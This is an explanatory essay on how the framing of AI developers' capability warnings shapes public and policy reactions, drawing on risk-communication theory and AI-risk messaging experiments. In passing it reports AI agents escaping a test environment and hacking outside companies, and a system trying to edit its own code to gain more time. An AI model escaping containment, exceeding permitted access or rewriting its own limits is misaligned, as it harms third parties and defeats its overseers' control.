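# How the Framing of AI Capability Warnings Shapes Public and Policy Reactions

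## What a capability warning is and the ways it can be heard

A capability warning is a public statement by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), or by its current or former staff, that a system can do something dangerous or soon will be able to. Such warnings have concerned mass-produced fake news, break-ins to computer networks, help with biological weapons and systems that escape their operators' control. The company behind a warning makes, and usually sells, the technology it warns about, and in most cases continues to develop it, so the audience has to work out what the company wants. Some people hear a demand to stop, while others hear a request to slow down, advice to prepare or an advertisement.

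Communication researchers use the term "frame" for the choice of what to stress in a message, such as which danger to describe, who is responsible and what should be done. Empirical research is needed to determine how much people's interpretation of a message depends on its frame, and how much it depends on the messenger, the example used or their existing opinions.

### From GPT-2 to the autumn of 2026

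OpenAI issued the first capability warning to draw wide attention in February 2019. It at first released only a smaller version of its text-writing program, GPT-2, because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce deceptive text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Most of its best-known signatories worked outside the leading companies, so the letter is a borderline case of a capability warning. Later that spring another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Associated Press reporter Veiga recounts in *New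 warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

Far more happened in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the dates up to July. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited security flaws nobody had noticed for nearly two decades, and gave it only to selected organisations. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later more than 1,000 employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to control the pace of AI development. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure,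 Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and Meta made a similar disclosure in early August. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as a reckless race. He called for more coordination across the industry, Kanchwala reported in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026).

### Warnings, harm reports and forecasts

A harm report describes something bad that has already happened. *Name it to tame it*, published by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes separate terms for harm and danger. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Most capability warnings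 describe something close to a hazard. Anthropic, by contrast, described an incident when it reported in 2025 that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies.

The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents too, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 fits both categories, since it reported a real intrusion into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and also told the public what the newest models could do when nobody had asked them to. Such cases make it hard to measure the effect of a warning, because the public may be reacting to the break-in and hardly at all to OpenAI's wording.

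The definition excludes general forecasts. Veiga's examples are the mathematicians Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, who warned less than a decade later that people would be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives. Neither was selling a machine or describing one that existed. The definition also excludes outside assessments, such as the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped shape and which calls the risk of losing control over AI "unusually ambiguous".

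Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. This is a capability warning, in which a developer names a dangerous ability and says it could arrive soon. Coxon's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade is also a capability warning, although it looks more like a forecast. It counts as a warning because he had just left one of the companies concerned and tied the danger to the self-improving systems that he said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build.

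### Two kinds of framing

In the best-known demonstration of framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same outcomes, described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

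Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each additional life counts a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain rescue to the gamble. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble to avoid them.

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) defines equivalence framing as presenting one aspect of an issue in different but logically equivalent ways. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of its ten attempts. This result can be accurately framed as three successes, which suggests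 a new danger, or as seven failures, which suggests a machine that does not yet work properly.

Listeners can learn different things from logically equivalent wordings. Brugman, drawing on work by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, points out that a speaker's choice between such wordings reveals something about the speaker's intent. A company that leads with the three successes seems alarmed, or perhaps proud, and a listener who wonders which it is will also be thinking about the company's motives, as well as its model.

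Emphasis framing means stressing different aspects of the same issue. One account of Mythos might focus on criminals who could use such a model to break into banks, and another on engineers who could use it to find and fix the same flaws first. Both would be accurate, but their readers would learn different things. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in which people who read about AI under a "social progress" frame reported more support for it than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including some of menacing machines from films, made no difference.

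According to a review that Brugman cites, about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. Some scholars object that an emphasis frame changes the information as well as the presentation, so its effect cannot be credited to framing alone. Others reply that politicians and journalists seldom just swap equivalent phrases, so experiments on emphasis come closer to real debate. The reply seems stronger for capability warnings, because real warnings differ in the danger they name and the remedy they propose. But the objection does limit the conclusions, because when an experiment changes the danger, the culprit and the remedy together, researchers cannot tell which change produced the effect.

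### One warning, four readings

Brugman also describes how the sociologists Benford and Snow divide emphasis frames into three kinds. Diagnostic frames identify the problem and who caused it, prognostic frames propose a solution, and motivational frames give people a reason to act together. A capability warning needs only a diagnosis. Suppose a company announces, "Our new model can break into a typical hospital network in under an hour." The sentence contains no remedy, so listeners will supply their own. What the company adds next can push them towards one interpretation or another.

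The stop reading takes a warning as a demand to end or ban the technology. It becomes the natural one if the announcement goes on:

> We know of no way to make such a model safe, and nobody should build another.

Under the slow reading, the company is asking for the technology to develop more slowly or under conditions:

> Hospitals need about two years to catch up. Until then, governments should not let any company, including ours, train a stronger model unless it has passed an independent safety test.

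The prepare reading treats the warning as advice to build defences, rules and skills before the capability spreads. For that, the company might write:

> Other developers will have models like this within a year. Today we are sending hospitals a list of the flaws this one found, and they should start fixing them this week.

And the sales-pitch reading takes the warning as promotion or lobbying, and discounts it. Few people would miss it here:

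> No rival model comes close. We are offering it to a small group of security partners first, and hospitals can apply for access now.

All four texts open with the same claim about hospitals. The stop, slow and prepare versions differ in the remedy they propose. Any of the texts can be heard as a sales pitch, depending on what the listener thinks of the speaker's motives. A sceptic can hear "nobody should build another" as an attempt to shut out competitors, and the independent safety test as a requirement that only a rich company could meet. The same sceptic may also believe that the model can break into hospitals, since a self-interested warning can be true. Restricted release, which means giving a model only to selected users because of what it can do, is especially easy to hear both ways, because it gives defenders a head start and also makes the product look exclusive.

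Careful wording does not guarantee that a statement will be read as intended. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" AI development, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. But ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff behind the same statement had urged the US government to slow the pace.

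### Why the reading matters

People act on what they think a warning means they should do. The table lists the behaviour one would expect from each reading if people took it seriously.

| Reading | Citizens | Firms | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Back a ban, oppose new data centres | Drop projects that depend on the technology | Prohibit training or sale |
| Slow | Support safety tests and treaties | Hold back releases if rivals do the same | Set conditions for release, negotiate with other states |
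| Prepare | Update devices, learn to spot AI-made fraud | Mend software, train staff | Pay for defences, write emergency plans |
| Sales pitch | Ignore the danger, or try the product | Buy access, or wait for the hype to pass | Discount the company's advice on regulation |

Misunderstanding a warning's purpose can cause harm. If hospital managers hear advice to prepare as a call for a ban, they may wait for a ban that never comes and leave the flaws unfixed. If they hear it as an advertisement, they may do nothing, or buy the product and assume that is enough. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown may attract customers with its warning.

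People who see a technology as risky may still support its use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One explanation they suggest is that people may rate AI as risky because they think it is consequential, not because they want to keep it out of use. The finding is a correlation between general attitudes, so it cannot show how anyone would respond to a particular warning, but it does make it unsafe to treat worry about AI as support for a ban.

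### Kinds of evidence

Controlled experiments offer the cleanest test of wording. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, so any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the versions. The same design can isolate a source effect, the difference in persuasion that comes from who speaks, if only the speaker's name changes. But experiments usually record survey answers given minutes after reading, without exposing people to an opponent's reply. Message tests rank several ready-made messages by how appealing or persuasive they are, often to help a campaign choose one. But a message that people rate as convincing may still not change their opinions.

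Polls can show how many people hold a view and, if pollsters repeat the same question, whether that number has changed. They can also separate opinion from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns. But the wording of a poll question is itself a frame, and polls are much weaker evidence about causes. In September 2026, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came within days of each other, after a summer of break-ins, and a poll taken that month could not have separated their effects.

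Case studies follow what officials, customers and journalists did over months, when the stakes were real, but they lack a comparison because nobody can rerun April 2026 with a differently worded announcement of Mythos. Company conduct is mainly evidence about whether a warning is a sales pitch. Advertising alone would not explain why a firm gives up revenue or accepts binding limits, though a warning is not shown to be false just because the firm profits from it. The policy record of laws, orders and official statements can show what governments did, when they did it and the reasons they gave, but seldom whether a warning or an incident led them to act.

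Theories of risk communication make predictions that all of these methods can test. Several depend on efficacy, the belief that a recommended response would work and that one can carry it out. The bare sentence about hospital networks does nothing to create that belief.

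## What theories of risk communication predict

For decades, researchers have studied how people respond to warnings about smoking, tornadoes, radon and climate change, and four of their explanations could apply to AI. A warning may frighten people without showing them what they can do about the danger, or it may come from a speaker with something to gain. People may remember similar warnings about harms that never happened, or they may believe a warning mainly because everyone around them repeats it.

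### Fear without a remedy

A fear appeal describes a serious and likely danger to get people to follow a recommendation. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) describes the model's steps.

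People first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they don't consider the warning any further. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US authorities advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was simple and inexpensive, but hardly anyone responded, because people underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

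If the threat seems serious, people then judge efficacy, which Witte divides into response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out). People who hold both beliefs try to control the danger, for example by putting on sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. People who doubt either one try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. When a message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on their experience and earlier beliefs.

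Witte's critical point is the moment when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Suppose a hospital manager is fairly confident that her staff can repair security flaws. News of an AI model that finds ten flaws a week may get them working, but if the model finds ten thousand, she may decide that repairs are pointless, even though her staff are as able as before. She would reach the critical point at once if she had very little confidence in them, and never if she had a great deal.

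The suspicion of manipulation resembles the reading of AI warnings as sales pitches. If Witte is right, a company that describes a terrible danger and offers no remedy will make some listeners more cynical about its motives, whatever they thought of it before.

Witte's model fits political action less well. Witte classifies angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as fear control, alongside denial and avoidance. But a protest can close a reactor, and a citizen who demands a ban on a type of AI may be trying to control the danger by the only means she has. Tests of the model on AI warnings should therefore count demands for a ban separately from denial.

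The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The largest review supports the agency's view. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. People who saw a fear appeal moved 0.29 standard deviations further towards the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than people who saw a milder message or none, which puts the average person in the fear-appeal group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those without one.

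These figures support Witte's advice to include a remedy, but they count against the prediction that fear without efficacy usually leads to denial. If that were true, the messages without an efficacy statement should have failed or backfired, but they worked about half as well as the others. Tannenbaum and colleagues also identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Individual experiments can still fit the theory much more closely. In an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, which the review includes, the threat had no effect on people who saw a low-efficacy message and an effect of 0.81 on those who saw a high-efficacy one.

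Highly frightening messages did not work better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. The difference was -0.05, with a margin of error wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Most of this research measured what people thought or intended. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2012), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then recorded behaviour, and six qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31, as Witte's model predicts. Six studies are weak evidence for a general law, but other research also suggests that behaviour is hard to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the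 54 measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined whether fear appeals have more effect when they tell people that the recommended action works (response efficacy) or that they are capable of taking it (self-efficacy). Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals that included response efficacy had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that left it out. Including self-efficacy made no measurable difference, but this result is weak because only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy on its own. If it holds, warnings about AI could still be effective even though ordinary citizens can do little about an AI model themselves, because they can believe that a law or a safety test would work.

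The health results may not carry over to AI warnings. About 80 per cent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, and the 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics had an average effect of only 0.06. One likely explanation is that a smoker who quits protects herself, while a voter's support for a carbon tax achieves nothing unless millions of others agree. Supporting the treaties or regulation that some AI warnings call for is more like supporting a carbon tax.

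Two experiments in Spain tested whether the way a climate forecast is presented changes public support for climate policy. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, showed 3,019 people a graph of global temperatures up to 2100. They randomly varied the forecast from 1.5 degrees of warming, with 15 per cent more extreme weather, to 4 degrees, with 200 per cent more. People then rated from 0 to 10 whether the state should pay for policies such as building renewable power plants, and whether they would accept higher taxes for them. The worse forecasts did not increase support for state spending or willingness to accept higher taxes. A year later, the researchers showed another 3,997 people a single forecast of 2.5 degrees and varied which disaster the text mentioned, such as floods, heatwaves or wildfires. Again, they found no consistent effect.

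Everyone in the first Spanish experiment saw a forecast of some warming, so the experiment compared more alarming forecasts with less alarming ones. Its result fits the earlier finding that extra fear adds little. Rodon and colleagues concede that a forecast for 2100 may have felt too distant to influence anyone. They also did not vary efficacy, so it is unclear whether evidence that the policies would work could have made the more alarming versions effective.

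On Witte's account, people should support action on AI more when a warning includes a remedy they believe in than when it describes the danger in more frightening terms. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same sentence about an AI model that can break into hospital networks. One group would then read about an even larger attack, and another about a safety test that had caught dangerous models before. If Witte is right, the second group should support action more, and the first should show more denial and more suspicion of the company.

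### A speaker with something to gain

A warning frightens only people who believe it, and an AI company may have reasons to warn even when its model is harmless. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it requires no sacrifice from the speaker. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that listeners can still learn from it, and that they can learn more when the speaker's interests are closer to their own. Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why acts that take money or effort can be more convincing. Such an act works when it takes less from those who have the quality they want to prove than from those who would be faking it.

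Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers here are invented. A listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. She believes that the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings bring publicity. After hearing a warning, her belief should be:

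(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27 per cent

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and the company warns about 18 of them. It also warns about 48 of the 80 harmless models, so only 18 of its 66 warnings are true.

Now suppose that a false warning would seriously harm the company, so it warns about a harmless model only 10 per cent of the time. It then issues 18 true warnings and 8 false ones, and a warning worded the same way as before should raise the listener's belief to about 69 per cent.

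| What the listener assumes | Chance of a warning if dangerous | Chance of a warning if harmless | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company warns regardless of the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| False warnings are cheap | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| False warnings are costly | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

The last column shows that when a company loses little by issuing false warnings, the listener learns more from silence than from a warning. If the company warns often, each warning is less informative, but when it then releases a model without one, the listener has good reason to worry less about that model.

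Independent evidence can make up for a speaker's lack of credibility. Suppose an outside laboratory tests the model and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A listener who put the probability of danger at 27 per cent after the company's warning should now put it at about 79 per cent. Without the warning, the same test would have taken her from 20 to 71 per cent, so the warning adds only eight points. This calculation assumes that the laboratory is independent. If the company chose the tests or held back awkward results, the listener should give the evidence less weight.

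People seem to notice when a speaker argues against their own interest. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a politician's speech that attacked a company for polluting a river. Students found the speech more convincing if they thought the politician had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than if they thought the politician was an environmentalist addressing environmentalists. The speech stayed the same, so this is a source effect. However, the politician was imaginary, and a company's motives for warning about its own product are harder to judge, because the warning can both damage the product's reputation and advertise its power.

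The theory predicts that an AI warning will persuade more people if they learn that the company gave something up to issue it, such as revenue from a delayed product. An outside test should persuade them more than a second statement from the company. Both effects should be largest among people who suspect that the company profits from alarm, whether or not it does.

### Warnings that seem to have been wrong

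Listeners also use false warnings to judge how often a speaker raises the alarm when nothing is wrong, so each false warning makes the next warning less credible. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examined this loss of credibility in *Cry Wolf* (1984). The best evidence of the harm it does comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and soon find out which were right.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Using casualties from 1986 to 2004 and allowing for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing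 more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that nearly 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false before the deadly 2011 season, and that the local forecaster James Spann blames some of the deaths on those false alarms.

How the cry-wolf effect works is less clear. Residents' estimates of how often warnings are false do not match the real rate in their county, and people differ widely on what they count as a false alarm. In the south-eastern United States, people who think false alarms are common are, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The effect is probably real, but people may not be counting failed warnings, and some other difference between places might explain the regional comparison.

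Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss some tornadoes. AI companies face the same choice with less feedback. A tornado warning expires within the hour, but a statement that a model "could soon" help criminals has no deadline, so the company never has to admit it was wrong, and the public may dismiss the statement long before there is enough evidence to judge it.

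*The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a stronger claim about AI. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for saying that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises a concern first, before the technology justifies it, and that others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology does justify the concern, they argue, people have learned to ignore it.

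The first step of this argument is plausible. If thousands of people watch the same technology and some need less evidence than others to speak out, the earliest warning will tend to come from someone who needs very little. Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply the evidence that the second step needs. They list incidents that the world ignored, including one in which a system from the company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. But people may have ignored these incidents because they did no harm, and not because earlier alarms had led people to stop heeding warnings.

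Events in the summer of 2026 also count against the claim that this happens to every concern. People had been warning about escaping AI for years, yet AI workers still published *Pacing the Frontier* about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins. They were responding to real break-ins, though, so earlier false alarms may still weaken a warning that doesn't follow an incident.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the 1990s, engineers warned of the "Y2K" problem, in which the many computers that stored years as two digits might treat 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had done less to prepare,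 also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for all their customers.

The quiet New Year was weak evidence about whether the fault had been dangerous. Suppose an observer had thought it 70 per cent likely that the fault was dangerous. She gave a quiet New Year a 95 per cent chance if the fault was dangerous but engineers had repaired it, and a 100 per cent chance if it was harmless. Afterwards, she should still think it about 69 per cent likely that the fault had been dangerous. People who concluded that it had almost certainly been harmless failed to account for the repairs.

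AI warnings differ from tornado warnings because acting on them can prevent the predicted harm. Taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so forecasters can count their false alarms. If hospitals treat an AI company's warning of a cyberattack as a reason to prepare and repair their networks, the attack may never happen, which would leave the company without evidence that its warning was correct.

To test these ideas, researchers could remind some people of an old AI warning that apparently came to nothing, then show everyone a new one. If the cry-wolf effect applies, the people who were reminded should believe the new warning less when it comes from the same company. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the reminder should also reduce belief when a different company warns about the same danger. And the drop should be much smaller among people who learn that preparation may have averted the earlier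 harm.

### Availability cascades

People also judge a warning by how many others repeat it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people repeat someone's description of a danger, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

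A cascade keeps going because some people lack information and treat what others say as evidence, while some protect their reputation by saying what their peers approve of or keeping their doubts to themselves. Activists, companies and officials who understand this process can try to start a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

A simple model of the first motive, adapted from work by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, shows how sensible people can all end up wrong. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real. People speak one after another, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first person reports her clue. The second also reports his own, because if it contradicts hers, the evidence is evenly balanced and he trusts his own clue. If the first two agree that the danger is real,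 a third person whose clue says otherwise is outnumbered two to one and should side with them. Everyone after her should do the same, whatever their own clues, so later speakers add no information.

The chance that two clues are both right is 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9. If the clues disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. So four in five cascades settle on the truth, and the rest on an error. The crowd is right more often than any single member, but a thousand people who agree are no more reliable than the first two whose clues matched.

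Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. After a television report linked Alar to cancer in children, apple sales fell, and the manufacturer withdrew it from food crops within months. Kuran and Sunstein consider the reaction far out of proportion, but US regulators did consider a breakdown product of Alar a probable cause of cancer, so the dispute is about how large the danger was. Cascades can also draw attention to serious hazards that officials have neglected, and people cannot tell from how fast a claim spreads whether the hazard is serious or exaggerated.

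Frightening material may spread especially well. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Material that provoked negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. It did not get them to do more of a tedious task that funded real tree planting, and it seemed to make them do less. That drop may partly reflect fatigue, since the approaches that reduced planting also took participants the longest. The result suggests that an alarming message about AI could draw more attention to the danger without getting people to do much about it.

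The theory predicts that two equally well-supported AI warnings can attract very different amounts of attention, depending on who happens to repeat them first. This is one possible explanation for the reach of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The theory also predicts that people will sound more certain in public than in an anonymous survey. An experiment could show everyone the same warning and tell some of them that 1,000 experts had endorsed it. Those people's belief in the warning should rise, then fall back if they learn that nearly all the experts relied on the same company report, but stay high if they learn that the experts examined the model separately.

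## Experiments in which people read AI warnings

People who read a warning about AI usually become more worried. Researchers have found this with headlines, news videos, short stories and long packets of articles. They know much less about what readers then want companies and governments to do, because most experiments measure belief in a danger and only a few measure support for a policy.

### How far one warning moves people

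In the simplest studies, people answer the same questions before and after a warning. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* covers ten surveys from 2023, each of 50 people, with participants from the United States and the Netherlands. The Observatory, which campaigns to draw attention to threats to human survival, showed each group an article or a video, such as a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

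*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 survey of another 300 Americans about a six-month pause, soon after the open letter that called for one. After participants saw one news item, support for a laboratory pause rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and support for government intervention if laboratories did not pause rose from 22 to 35 per cent. Support for a laboratory pause was highest afterwards, at 54 per cent, among people who saw a CNN item featuring the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a CNBC item featuring the New York University professor Gary Marcus. Both items had the case for a pause in their titles. Support fell among people who saw Fox News coverage, whose titles did not mention a pause.

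That pattern is consistent with people adopting the remedy a message proposes. But the items also differed in speaker, outlet and format. With 50 people in a group, a result of 54 per cent also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Before-and-after studies have another weakness. Participants who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see, and some will change their answers to match. Without a second group that reads something else, researchers can't tell how much of the change came from the article. The same doubt applies to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people at a Harvard book talk before and after the event.

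Comparing two warnings avoids part of this problem, since readers of both have the same reason to oblige the researchers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one AI danger, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the one with a victim raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found it more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one. So a company can make a warning about a future danger vivid before anyone has been hurt, though vividness is not evidence that the danger is real.

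Experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings, including part of *Situational Awareness*, a capability warning in the strict sense by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

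The experiment is too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups of that size, a researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, three times the average effect of fear appeals in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Also, only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

### Extinction and present harms

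Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

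Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone or political slant.

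In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be. The second experiment therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately, and the third asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made extinction-type outcomes seem more plausible, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. They raised the rating for those harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but there was only a weak sign of this in the third. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

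One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance.

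This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the distraction that critics have in mind, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a parliament has limited time, a newspaper has limited space and a foundation cannot spend the same money on research into both extinction and bias. Hoes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that talk about distant dangers need not take attention away from present harms.

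The results mean that an AI company that warns about extinction is addressing people who are already more worried about something else. A reader who mainly fears unemployment may agree that AI could escape control and still judge the company by what it proposes to do about jobs.

### Human-like wording and catastrophic content

AI companies often describe their models as if they were people who think, decide or want things. Critics say this anthropomorphic language leads the public to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

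Most participants read a packet of neutral articles, seven or eight pages long, about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these packets described the systems in human-like terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared the changes in their answers between the two versions.

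When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured the wording having no effect on 12 of their 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They caution that years of exposure to such language might still have an effect that a single session cannot show.

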